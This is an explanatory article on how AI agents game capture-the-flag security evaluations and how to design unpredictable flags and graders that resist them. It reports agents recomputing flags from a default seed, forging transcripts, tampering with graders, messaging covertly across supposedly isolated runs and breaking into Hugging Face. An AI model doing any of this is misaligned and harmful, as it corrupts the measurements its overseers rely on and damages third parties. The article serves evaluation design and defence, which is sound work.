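# Gaming capture-the-flag scorers by recovering the flag, and designing graders that resist it

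## What a captured flag proves and how a scorer can be fooled

A capture-the-flag evaluation tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use software tools, can break into a computer system. The evaluator places a secret string, the flag, inside the system, and the agent passes if it returns that string. An agent that can compute the flag without breaking in can fool a scorer that only compares strings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark called ExploitGym in July 2026 discovered within hours how the benchmark generated its flags. From then on, they could produce the flag for any of their tasks.

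A correct flag is still useful evidence, but how much it proves depends on how easily the agent could have obtained it without solving the task as intended. That depends mostly on how the evaluator built the task.

### A task from start to finish

The format comes from competitions in which human teams solve security puzzles for points. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 tasks from four such competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. The fastest team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. Tasks include faulty websites, weak encryption and compiled programs that the competitor has to reverse-engineer.

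Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can exploit a badly written search box. She sets up two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers. One is the agent's workspace, with a command line and the usual security tools. The other is the target, the machine or program the agent has to break into, and it runs the catalogue website of an imaginary library. The flag is in a file on the target that only the administrator's account can open. She gives the agent the website's network address and tells it to retrieve the flag.

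The agent notices that the site's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. It uses this flaw to get the administrator's password, logs in, opens the file and submits the string it finds there. A short program called the grader, or more often the scorer, compares the submission with the stored answer and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A model or a person can do the same job. The evaluation software also keeps a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls, their output and sometimes its reasoning. In the simplest version of the format, the transcript has no effect on the score.

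Cybench has much the same layout. In one of its tasks, the agent also receives a copy of the target's source files to study for weaknesses. The copy contains a dummy flag, and only the target server holds the real one.

Evaluators adopted flags because successful attacks take different forms. Confirming that an agent ran a command on someone else's server requires a different test from confirming that it copied records out of a database. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the flag from human competitions as a single measure for both, one that a program can check without judgement. The paper also uses flags because language models in particular may report break-ins they hallucinated, and requiring the flag stops them from getting credit for these.

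Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say that evaluators use scores to follow trends in what models can do and to inform decisions about using them in the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023, and as part of that work its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports capture-the-flag results for a new Anthropic model. A false pass adds error to a measure that already differs from a real intrusion because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a competition task typically demonstrates one skill in isolation.

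### From flag to capability

A correct flag is evidence of a break-in only to the extent that it is improbable without one. A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let *b* be the share of tasks on which the agent really breaks in, and *q* the chance that it gets the flag anyway on one of the others. If every real break-in yields the flag, the share of passes that are genuine is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*).

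With *b* at 20% and *q* at 1%, about 96% of passes are genuine. If the agent can compute every flag, *q* is 100%, the genuine fraction falls to *b*, and the evaluator learns nothing from a pass. On a hard benchmark, if the agent can really break into only 1% of the targets and *q* is still 1%, only about half of its passes are genuine. If a task is accidentally impossible, every pass is false. So a leak that hardly matters on easy tasks can account for most of the passes on the hardest ones, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

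Plain guessing contributes very little to *q*. A random flag of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Competition flags are often less random (one in Cybench contains the phrase "mistakes-off-the-page"). Even so, CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none had guessed correctly. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts of six models on 240 challenges and traced one of 1,056 recovered flags to a lucky guess.

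What keeps *q* low is a set of assumptions about the design:

- The flag is unpredictable, so that nobody can work it out from other information.
- The flag sits only behind the barrier, with no copy in the agent's workspace or on the open internet.
- The comparison is honest: the grader compares the real submission with the real answer, and the verdict it records is the one it reached.
- The barrier is the one the evaluator meant to test.

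The last of these concerns what the break-in demonstrates, not whether the agent broke in. In the library task, a pass should mean that the agent can exploit a faulty search box, and breaking in through some other weakness does not show that.

### Five ways a pass can mislead

Each assumption can fail, and an evaluator who also relies on the transcript must assume that it is truthful. A pass can therefore mislead in five ways.

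| Kind of pass | What fails | Example in the library task | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag recovery: working out how the flag was generated | Unpredictability | The flag is a scrambled form of the task's name, and the agent repeats the scrambling | Cheating |
| Finding the answer elsewhere | Storage only behind the barrier | A forgotten setup file in the agent's workspace contains the flag | Usually cheating; sometimes only a leak |
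| Breaking in by an unintended route | The match between barrier and test | The agent ignores the search box and gets in through an outdated upload page | Real capability under the wrong heading |
| Grader tampering: interfering with the grading code, its inputs or its records | Honest comparison | The agent replaces the stored answer with its own submission | Cheating |
| Falsifying the record | Honest transcript | The agent computes the flag, then makes the log show a break-in | Cheating |

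An agent can recover a benchmark's flags if the benchmark derives them from a secret value, called the seed or key, and the agent obtains that value. The derivation often uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Anyone who has the key and knows the derivation can compute every flag in the set.

Computing a flag is sometimes legitimate, though. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reproduces a Cybench challenge called Dynastic, which gives the participant an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it. Reversing the encryption is the whole task, so an agent that does it should pass. The evaluator therefore has to determine whether the agent derived the flag by solving the task's puzzle or by working out the procedure that generated the flag. Milner and colleagues faced this problem when they sorted flags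 that had appeared only in an agent's reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the agent had derived the flag in 115 of 127 such cases and recalled it from training in nine others.

An agent can find the flag somewhere other than the target. CAISI's reviewers caught OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 retrieving published walkthroughs of Cybench challenges, and they also found a Cybench solution string in a configuration file that agents could open. In a more recent run that Milner and colleagues describe, a network fault kept Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching its target, and it took the flag from a write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository. A grader that compares strings would record this as a solved web-security challenge.

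Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Hamin and Edelman attribute 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs to successful cheating, and call that a lower bound. Milner and colleagues found that 31.0% of the flags recovered on Cybench, and 16.2% across all four benchmarks they studied, had neither an observed attack nor a verified derivation behind them. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, including failures, and covers only answers that agents found online. Milner and colleagues counted only recovered flags, used newer models, and included flags that an agent could read in its surroundings without any exploit. Of the unsupported flags, 151 were exposed in this way, while 17 came from memory or outside lookup. Milner and colleagues also concede that on trivial challenges a real exploit can look like a shortcut. Their 31.0% is better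 read as the share of recovered flags that lack proof of a solve than as a rate of cheating.

An agent that opens a folder and finds the flag may have broken no rule, and definitions of cheating differ on such cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* limits the term to shortcuts to the goal that are out of scope or against the rules. By that standard, every model in its analysis attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, which the model undermines by exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how someone implemented it. On a companion page, NIST, which publishes CAISI's work, adds that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. The definition by effect is more useful for judging a score, because an exposed flag spoils the measurement whether or not the agent knew it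 was cheating.

It fits unintended routes less well. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an input that triggers a known vulnerability in real software and asks it to build a working attack from there. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the assigned vulnerability in only 157 of those cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used it in 120. Often the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby and switched to it. In a few runs it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability in its own right, and they are surely right that a model that finds its own way in is no less worrying than one that uses the assigned flaw. They leave these runs out of the main score because they want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, and because agents may already know of other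 flaws in old software. Some of the gap may not reflect new discoveries, since the rules also disqualify an agent that reproduces a known public exploit.

Some unintended routes show hardly any skill. In one CAISI test, the agent was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and it passed because the grader checked only whether the server was down. That test used a crashed server as proof instead of a flag, but any grader that checks an effect and infers the cause can make the same mistake. Hamin and Edelman put such passes at 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark.

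Grader tampering is a particular danger in security tests. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that these tests measure the ability to find and exploit weaknesses, which is also the ability needed to cheat. The containers and the grading code are software too, and have their own flaws. If the target is a well-hardened cryptographic library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, attacking the test may be easier. They conclude that the evaluation environment has to be more secure than the target inside it.

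### Checks on the result and checks on the method

An output-based check tests what the agent submits, such as the flag, regardless of how the agent got it. It takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time, but it can't distinguish a computed flag from a captured one.

In a process-based check, a person or a model judge examines how the agent obtained its result, usually by reading the transcript, and decides whether the run used the intended method. A model judge is a language model or an agent built on one.

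A third option, the replay check, runs the submitted exploit again without the agent, on a fresh target that holds a new flag.

Comparing flags is not enough to enforce some rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new instruction for the test in which GPT-4o flooded the server. The agent must use the vulnerability named in the task, and causing the same outcome by other means counts as a failure. Enforcing this requires a person or program to read the run. Wang and colleagues likewise call flag capture necessary but not sufficient, and their published method counts a run as a success only if a model judge also finds that the agent used the assigned vulnerability. The choice of check can change scores considerably. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags with an observed attack behind them, the scores of all six models fell by between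 17.4% and 22.6%, though that strict rule also excludes legitimately derived flags.

If a scorer reads the transcript, the agent has a reason to forge it. The agents in the July 2026 case wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, and many were interested in altering their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

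## How AI agents recomputed ExploitGym's flags in July 2026

ExploitGym's published grader checks both the flag and the method, but OpenAI seems to have run only the flag check. OpenAI's agents didn't know this, which explains much of what they did once they could compute their flags.

### The benchmark and its published grader

Wang and colleagues released ExploitGym in May 2026. Academics designed it, and co-authors at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments. Each of its 898 tasks starts from a real vulnerability. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg. Another 185 involve V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system.

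The agent receives the program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it. The evaluator normally withholds the patch, which would reveal the root cause. The agent can attack the target repeatedly and reset it to a clean state.

ExploitGym carefully restricts access to the flag. In the tasks on ordinary programs, the target runs under an account with very few permissions, alongside a small helper program that can read the flag. The agent can use the helper only once it can run its own code inside the target. In the Linux tasks, the flag is on a disk that the agent cannot access even with administrator rights inside its sandbox.

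A correct flag passes only the first stage of the published test. In the second stage, the model judge, itself an AI agent, receives the full transcript, the task materials and every file the tested agent produced. The judge is meant to catch agents that did not use the assigned vulnerability, so it should also reject a flag that the tested agent calculated, provided the transcript showed the calculation.

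Wang and colleagues describe the flag as "dynamically generated", meaning that the software creates it when setting up the target instead of storing one fixed string with the task. Such a flag isn't necessarily random, because a program can calculate a value afresh each time and still get a result that an outsider could have predicted.

### The grader that OpenAI ran

The fullest account of the July runs comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. They say it is "our understanding" that OpenAI did not implement the second stage at all. If so, an agent could have passed by submitting the right string, wherever it came from. They give no reason for the omission.

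The instructions for OpenAI's agents, however, named the vulnerability each agent had to use and stated that any other approach would fail. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by someone who had studied the benchmark for an earlier analysis, quotes the version of the instructions that ExploitGym's developers used in their own runs. In that version, the exploit had to rely on the given vulnerability "for a meaningful primitive", such as the ability to read or write memory at will. Triggering the bug and then getting in some other way would not count. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, its grader did not enforce the requirement to use the given vulnerability.

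For many of them, following the rule meant failing. Some real vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program, and it isn't always easy to tell which ones. The blog post reports an emailed estimate from the ExploitGym team that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual security defences switched off. If OpenAI had switched the defences on, the solvable share would probably have been much lower. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 adds that, in the company's own evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board were among them.

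### How the agents worked out the flags

OpenAI began launching the runs on the evening of 7 July. They involved at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Many ran for several days, whereas agents in the published experiments had two hours. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

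The isolation failed because the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave messages for one another there. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had already done this in May. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, but within two days new agents had found another way to leave messages.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main board by asking for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the faulty code's output, which made the bug useless for getting the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

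One of those messages mattered more than the rest. Within an hour of the board's creation, an agent called c03220 suggested that the benchmark probably computed its flags with HMAC, from some details of the task and a default seed:

flag = HMAC(seed, task details)

An agent can learn the details of its own task, so only the seed protects the flag, and anyone who has the software or its documentation can find a default seed. The label on c03220's message described the method as public and confirmed by a paper. Some agents had discussed the same idea on a smaller, older board, but Wijk and colleagues could not date those posts, so c03220 may not have been first.

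At this point the formula was only a guess. Later an agent called V8SAME extracted the real flag from its target, compared it with the value computed from the default seed, and reported to the board that they matched. Two such codes practically never match by accident, so if that report was correct, at least one target in OpenAI's own installation used the default seed.

Wijk and colleagues call the method "fully general", which is probably right. The task details are an input to the formula, so the same calculation works for every target unless some targets use a different seed. But the only match they describe is V8SAME's, and they don't report repeating the calculation themselves. Another agent, 49903, put its confidence in the seed at above 90%.

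### Why they did not simply submit them

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second stage. They called the scorer "causal" because they thought it would check how they had obtained the flag. They expected a model to search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag and disqualify the run if no proper exploit came before it.

On that theory, an agent that had seen the computed flag could no longer benefit from a genuine exploit later in the run. Agents that had seen it described themselves as "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 told it that agents on the board knew how to get the flag but couldn't use it, because the scorer was strictly causal.

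PHASEONE[big] set out to make a computed flag look like a captured one, and it assigned work to hundreds of other agents. Some tried to replace their targets with versions that the assigned bug could defeat. Others tried to alter their transcripts or interfere with the grader. These projects probably made up most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

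If METR's understanding is correct, nobody was running the published judge that the agents were trying to get around, but it still affected their behaviour. It probably discouraged some agents from submitting a computed flag straight away, which kept some false passes out of OpenAI's results. It also gave agents their only reason to tamper with transcripts. Some agents came to think their own runs were already lost because of it, and others recruited them for experiments that could crash a run, arguing that they had no score left to lose.

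Turning on the judge would have fixed the grader, at least when transcripts were truthful. It probably would not have changed the agents' behavior, because they already acted as if the judge were on. A secret, random seed would have made the flags impossible to compute, but agents with unsolvable tasks would still have had a reason to look for another way to cheat. OpenAI needed to fix both the grader and the unsolvable tasks, and the tasks are the harder problem.

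### The attack on Hugging Face and the reasons for it

Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they had found exposed online. They reached private data and several internal systems before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

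Agents that could already compute their flags had no obvious need to steal anything. To find out what they were after, Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every motive it detected. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer (its source code, information about it or direct access to it), 89 in solutions or transcripts of other runs, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 in helping the other agents. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

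In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The company had connected its agents to the break-in only the day before, and it called these findings preliminary.

OpenAI's technical report, published five weeks later, still treats the break-in as an attempt to steal answers, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." It also says that models sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader, which is much closer to METR's account. But its discussion of cheating doesn't mention that the agents could compute the flags. A reader who had only OpenAI's account would conclude that the answers needed better protection,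 and would not learn that the benchmark's flag scheme was itself broken.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Most of the agents in METR's sample were interested in solutions too. A transcript of someone else's run is useful for either purpose, because it may contain a working exploit and may show how the scorer treated it. Wijk and colleagues admit they often couldn't separate the two motives. OpenAI's report also documents real thefts of benchmark material. Agents downloaded a private archive and a much larger private file belonging to CyberGym, an older benchmark from which ExploitGym took many of its tasks.

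METR's ordering still seems more plausible. Many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution, so they were unlikely to hope to steal one. They had the flag, or could easily get it, but lacked a way to make it acceptable to the judge. CyberGym's answers would also have been of limited use, since they are inputs that trigger a bug, and agents in ExploitGym receive such an input at the start.

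The exact percentages are less reliable than the ordering. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the two models in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they had no time to check the motive labels in detail. All 100 agents also joined in the same hour, when the board was full of talk about the scorer, so agents that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

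Missing data is a smaller worry. To check how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. But most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

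### Whether a computed flag ever earned a pass

The published evidence doesn't settle what the agents finally submitted, and Wijk and colleagues say they did not investigate this carefully. A large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the runs shut them down. These agents may never have submitted anything. Some transcripts also break off before the end.

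Agent 49903 is the closest thing to a case. Shortly before it submitted, it considered tampering with the grading process but decided against it, because it thought the evidence for the computed flag was already good enough and tampering might make it fail the task. It seems to have been about to submit a computed flag, hoping that the scorer would only compare strings. Wijk and colleagues don't report what it submitted or how OpenAI's grader scored it.

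OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly, and these included nearly all the tasks discussed on the board. The agents on the board had access to the formula. If one of them had submitted a correct computed flag to a grader that only compared strings, its task should have dropped out of the 198. This suggests that agents made few such submissions on those tasks, unless OpenAI left the July runs out of its count or removed passes it recognised as cheating.

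The other 700 tasks are harder to interpret. If the authors are right that 30% to 40% of the benchmark is impossible by the intended route, about 270 to 360 tasks should have gone unsolved by every model. Only 198 did. On these figures, models have given correct answers to at least 70 tasks, and perhaps as many as 160, that the estimate would class as impossible. The estimate may be too high. Some agents also probably got in through a different bug, as they often did in the published experiments, and a grader without a judge would count that as a success. Computed flags could explain part of the gap too, but nothing in the figures favors that explanation over the others.

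METR's investigation could have missed such passes, because it covered only agents that had used the main message board, and only up to 13 July. An agent that worked out the formula alone and submitted its flag without telling anyone would not appear in the data. Nor would an agent that did so between 13 July and 20 July, when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running.

OpenAI could not tell from its old scores alone whether agents had captured the flags or computed them, because both produce the same entry in the results. It would have to check the records of the runs.

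## Generating flags that an agent cannot recompute

OpenAI looked for computed flags because ExploitGym's flags were predictable. An evaluator can write one fixed flag for each task, derive every flag from a secret key, or draw a new random flag for every run.

### Fixed, derived and random flags

A fixed flag is a string stored with the task, the same for every agent on every run. An agent that has seen the flag, perhaps in a published solution or in its training data, can produce it without breaking in. One leak spoils the task for every later model until someone changes the string. The design is popular because the evaluator stores only one string per task and needs no setup code.

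For a derived flag, the benchmark's software combines a secret key K with some facts about the run:

flag = HMAC(K, task name, run number)

Each run gets a different flag, so a flag from an earlier run won't pass. The evaluator stores only K, from which her grader can recompute any flag. But anyone who learns K can compute the flag for every task and run, past or future.

To create a random flag, the setup program gets a new string from the operating system's cryptographic random number generator, writes it into the target and keeps a copy for the grader. An agent has no formula to discover because the flag isn't derived from anything else. The evaluator has to keep a record for each run.

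| Design | What an agent must learn | What one leak exposes | What the evaluator stores | Repeating a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The string | One task, for every agent and every run | One string per task | Same flag automatically |
| Derived | K and the formula | One flag if the flag leaks; all of them if K leaks | One key | Same flag from the same inputs |
| Random | That run's flag | One run | One string per run | Same flag if the evaluator reloads it from the record |

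Random flags are better for most evaluations. Deriving flags makes sense when the machines that set up targets can't share a database with the ones that grade, but then the security of every flag depends on one secret.

### What HMAC does with the key

HMAC is built on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short code of fixed length. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing one letter of the input changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown, unpredictable input from its code. Anyone can hash a task's name, because hash functions are public and use no key, but computing an HMAC also requires the key. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti published the specification in 1997 as RFC 2104, and NIST later issued it as a US federal standard, FIPS 198-1.

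With SHA-256, the calculation has three steps:

1. Add zeros to the key until it fills one 64-byte block. (If the key is longer than that, hash it first.)
2. Combine the padded key with a fixed, published pattern called the inner pad. Put the message after it and hash the whole thing.
3. Combine the padded key with a different published pattern, the outer pad. Put the result of step 2 after it and hash again.

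In symbols, with H for the hash function, K′ for the padded key, ⊕ for combining two strings bit by bit and ‖ for joining them end to end:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

HMAC's second pass prevents an attack that is possible if a designer simply uses SHA-256 to hash the key followed by the message. Someone who knows the resulting hash can compute the hash for certain longer messages without knowing the key. Those messages contain padding that no sensible task name would include, so the weakness would rarely matter for flags. Still, every major programming language has a tested version of HMAC, so there is little reason to invent a substitute.

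If the designer joins the message's fields without a separator, run 12 of the task "parser1" and run 2 of the task "parser11" both produce the message "parser112" and get the same flag. A separator that can't appear in a task name prevents this.

If K is long, random and secret, an agent that has captured a hundred genuine flags is no closer to computing the next one, even if it knows everything else about the system. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and cryptographers have followed that rule ever since. The rule suits benchmarks because researchers want to publish their code so that others can check it. A formula is also easy to guess, as the July agents showed, but their guess would have been harmless if the flags had depended on a secret key.

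### Default keys and predictable inputs

Benchmark developers may supply a default key so that newcomers can run the software without any setup. But a key in a public repository is no longer secret. This is worse than using fixed flags, which leak one at a time, because anyone with the key can compute every flag, including those for runs that haven't started yet.

A warning in the documentation is a weak fix, because some users won't read it. The software should generate a random key when someone installs it, or not start until it has one. A key that a person makes up, such as the benchmark's name followed by the year, is only slightly better than a default key.

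Wang and colleagues describe ExploitGym's flags as "dynamically generated". Liu and colleagues say the same of PACEbench's flags and add that each one is "unique". This still leaves open whether an agent could recompute them, because a flag computed from a task's name and a published key is also unique.

A predictable string can look random. NYU OSIRIS Lab's *Bugcrowd Student Finale CTF 2025 Writeup* describes a website in a hacking competition that made the secret codes in its password-reset links by joining the user's e-mail address to the current time in milliseconds and hashing the result with MD5, an older hash function. The 32-character code looked random, but the address was public, and anyone who requests a reset knows roughly when the server handled it. Even someone who knew only the day would have just 86.4 million times to try, which is few for a computer.

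Ordinary random-number functions can also produce flags that an agent can recompute. Many were designed for simulations, where researchers want to reproduce the sequence, and some programs seed them from the clock. A programmer should instead use a function intended for secrets, such as Python's `secrets.token_hex(16)`, which returns a suitable 128-bit flag.

### How many guesses an agent would need

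Security engineers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. A secret that is equally likely to take any of 2ⁿ values has *n* bits. Processing a secret cannot add entropy, so a flag derived from a 32-bit seed can take at most 4.3 billion values for a given task, however long the flag is.

The table assumes ten million trials a second, which is a modest rate for simple hashing, and some way of recognising the right answer.

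| What the agent does not know | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the key is a published default | 1 | One computation |
| A four-digit number | 10,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| The millisecond, on a known day | 86.4 million | About 9 seconds |
| A 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | About 7 minutes |
| A 64-bit seed | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 58,000 years |
| A 128-bit key or flag | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁴ years |

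On average, the search finds the flag halfway through. A 64-bit flag is less secure than its search time suggests, because a million times as much computing power would cut that time to about three weeks. Guessing is not a concern at 128 bits, since a billion guesses at a random flag succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

An agent that guesses seeds needs a way to recognise the right one. Without a true flag to compare against, it has to submit the flag from each guess to the grader, which can count the attempts and stop accepting them. Once it has one true flag, it can do the whole search on its own machine, computing the flag each seed would give for that task until one matches. With a 128-bit flag and a 32-bit seed, the chance that any wrong seed matches is about 1 in 10²⁹, so the seed it finds is almost certainly the right one.

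If one seed protects the whole benchmark, an agent that honestly solves the easiest task gets a true flag that compromises all the others. In the arithmetic given earlier, one genuine solve raises *q*, the chance of a correct flag without a break-in, to 100% on every task the agent can't solve. V8SAME's captured flag was so useful to the July agents for the same reason, although with a published default they had only one seed to test.

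In 2014, PicoCTF, an online hacking competition for school students created at Carnegie Mellon University, gave each puzzle its own secret. Burket, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* that most of the varying flags were a hash of that secret and a version number. The programs that prepared and graded the puzzle could each compute the flag without looking anything up. Someone who found one secret could compute all the flags for that puzzle, but not the flags for other puzzles.

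Separate keys don't help if the target holds them. An agent that breaks into the target, as the task requires, could take the key along with the flag and use the key to compute the flags for later runs. The setup program should compute the flag elsewhere and pass only the flag to the target.

### What competitions learned from giving teams different flags

PicoCTF's organisers varied the flags to catch teenagers copying. In 2014, 9,738 students in 3,185 eligible teams worked on 66 puzzles for twelve days, long enough for answers to spread. Ten of the puzzles came in 100 versions each, and the software assigned versions to teams at random. If a team submitted a flag that was correct only for a different version, it had probably copied it.

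Teams submitted 127,412 flags to these ten puzzles, and 1,081 of them (0.8%) fitted that description. After removing repeated attempts, Burket and colleagues counted 530 cases, spread over 460 teams. With 100 versions for 3,185 teams, about 32 teams shared each version, so roughly one copied flag in a hundred would have passed unnoticed. Giving every team a unique flag would have exposed those copies too. The organisers had tried creating versions on demand, but it became too slow as more players joined.

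Giving teams different flags also helped the organisers trace leaks. One student posted videos of his solutions on YouTube, including the flag "flag_2238" for a puzzle called Javascrypt. Teams with other versions of the puzzle then submitted that flag much more often. Because each team had its own combination of flags, the organisers could usually identify who had leaked the solutions and ask them to take them down.

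The method works only if nobody can guess the flags, and students could probably guess some of PicoCTF's. The flags for a puzzle called Substitution were the titles of Disney songs. It had 165 of the 530 cases counted as copying, more than any other puzzle, and Javascrypt had 124. A puzzle whose flag included 40 random-looking characters had three. Burket and colleagues think long flags are harder to pass on by word of mouth. As evidence, they note that copied song titles were more likely than usual to contain spaces, although the decrypted message had none. But a student guessing at Disney songs would also type the spaces, and any wrong guess that matched another version's flag would count as copying, so some of the 165 cases were probably guesses.

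AI agents can also share flags. Wijk and colleagues report that in July 2026, some agents with the same task formed what they called "exact task teams" to solve it or cheat on it together. With a fixed flag, one agent that found it could have passed it to the whole team. If every run has its own random flag, a shared one fails. The grader can also identify the run it came from by comparing wrong answers with the flags issued to other runs, since two random 128-bit strings will almost never match by chance.

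Varying a puzzle between teams can introduce bugs. One PicoCTF puzzle hid its message with a random key between 0 and 255. In one of the 100 versions the key was 0, which leaves the message unchanged, so teams with that version could read the flag without decoding it. In another puzzle, the grader was meant to strip stray formatting from submissions but also removed a final "t" or "d", so it rejected correct answers for about one version in thirteen. The organisers had solved several versions by hand before the competition and missed this bug. Both errors are reasons to keep the random part simple by using a flag of fixed length and alphabet that doesn't affect the task's difficulty.

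### Storing hashes and limiting submissions

A designer can avoid keeping the flag in readable form by storing only its hash. The grader hashes the agent's submission and compares the result with the stored hash. If the flag is a random 128-bit string, nobody could recover it from the hash, even if the hash were public. But if the flag is a song title, anyone with the hash can find it by hashing a list of titles until one matches.

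An agent searching for a seed can check its guesses against a flag's hash as well as against the flag itself. If the designer derives a flag from a 32-bit seed and publishes the flag's hash, the agent can test every seed without solving any task.

Many older challenges depend on this kind of storage. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training environment from 658 competition challenges in a public archive. Some have fixed flags, which the archive stores as SHA-256 hashes with a program that checks players' answers. Players can run this program as often as they like, which is risky if the flag is short or meaningful but harmless if it is long and random. People also had to capture and record these flags by hand, and Zhuo and colleagues found four bugs in the collection.

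An agent with neither a hash nor a checking program must test its guesses by submitting them to the grader, so a limit on submissions helps. If there are *N* equally likely flags and the grader allows *n* different guesses, a guessing agent succeeds with probability *n*/*N*. PicoCTF didn't limit submissions or penalize wrong ones, and its teams made nearly seven wrong submissions for every correct one on the ten varying puzzles. If every Javascrypt flag had four digits, like "flag_2238", a script that tried one number every 100 seconds could have tried all 10,000 before the competition ended. With a limit of ten guesses, it would have had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flag.

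With random 128-bit flags, limiting submissions adds almost no security. A limit is still useful because a designer can be wrong about how random the flags are, and because an evaluator should review any run in which the agent uses up its submissions. A limit of one would be too strict, since an honest agent may leave off the wrapper around the flag or copy an extra space, and shouldn't lose a genuine solve for it.

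### Keeping random flags reproducible

Some designers prefer derived flags because they want reproducible results, and the same seed will produce the same flag next year. A random flag can be just as reproducible if the evaluator records it on the grader's side and loads it again to repeat a run exactly. At 16 bytes each, the flags for 100,000 runs take up only 1.6 megabytes.

She will seldom need the old flag, though. Another researcher who wants to check a result needs the same vulnerable program, security settings and instructions, but the flag can change because the task's difficulty shouldn't depend on it.

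Changing the flag also makes publication easier. To help weaker models, Zhuo and colleagues gave them hints from solutions that human players had posted online. They collected 8,361 write-ups and matched 252 of them to 150 challenges. They then had to remove any flags from the text, and two of the researchers checked the matched write-ups for leaks. If every run has a new random flag, the scorer will reject a flag copied from an old write-up, and evaluators can publish whole transcripts without editing out the flags.

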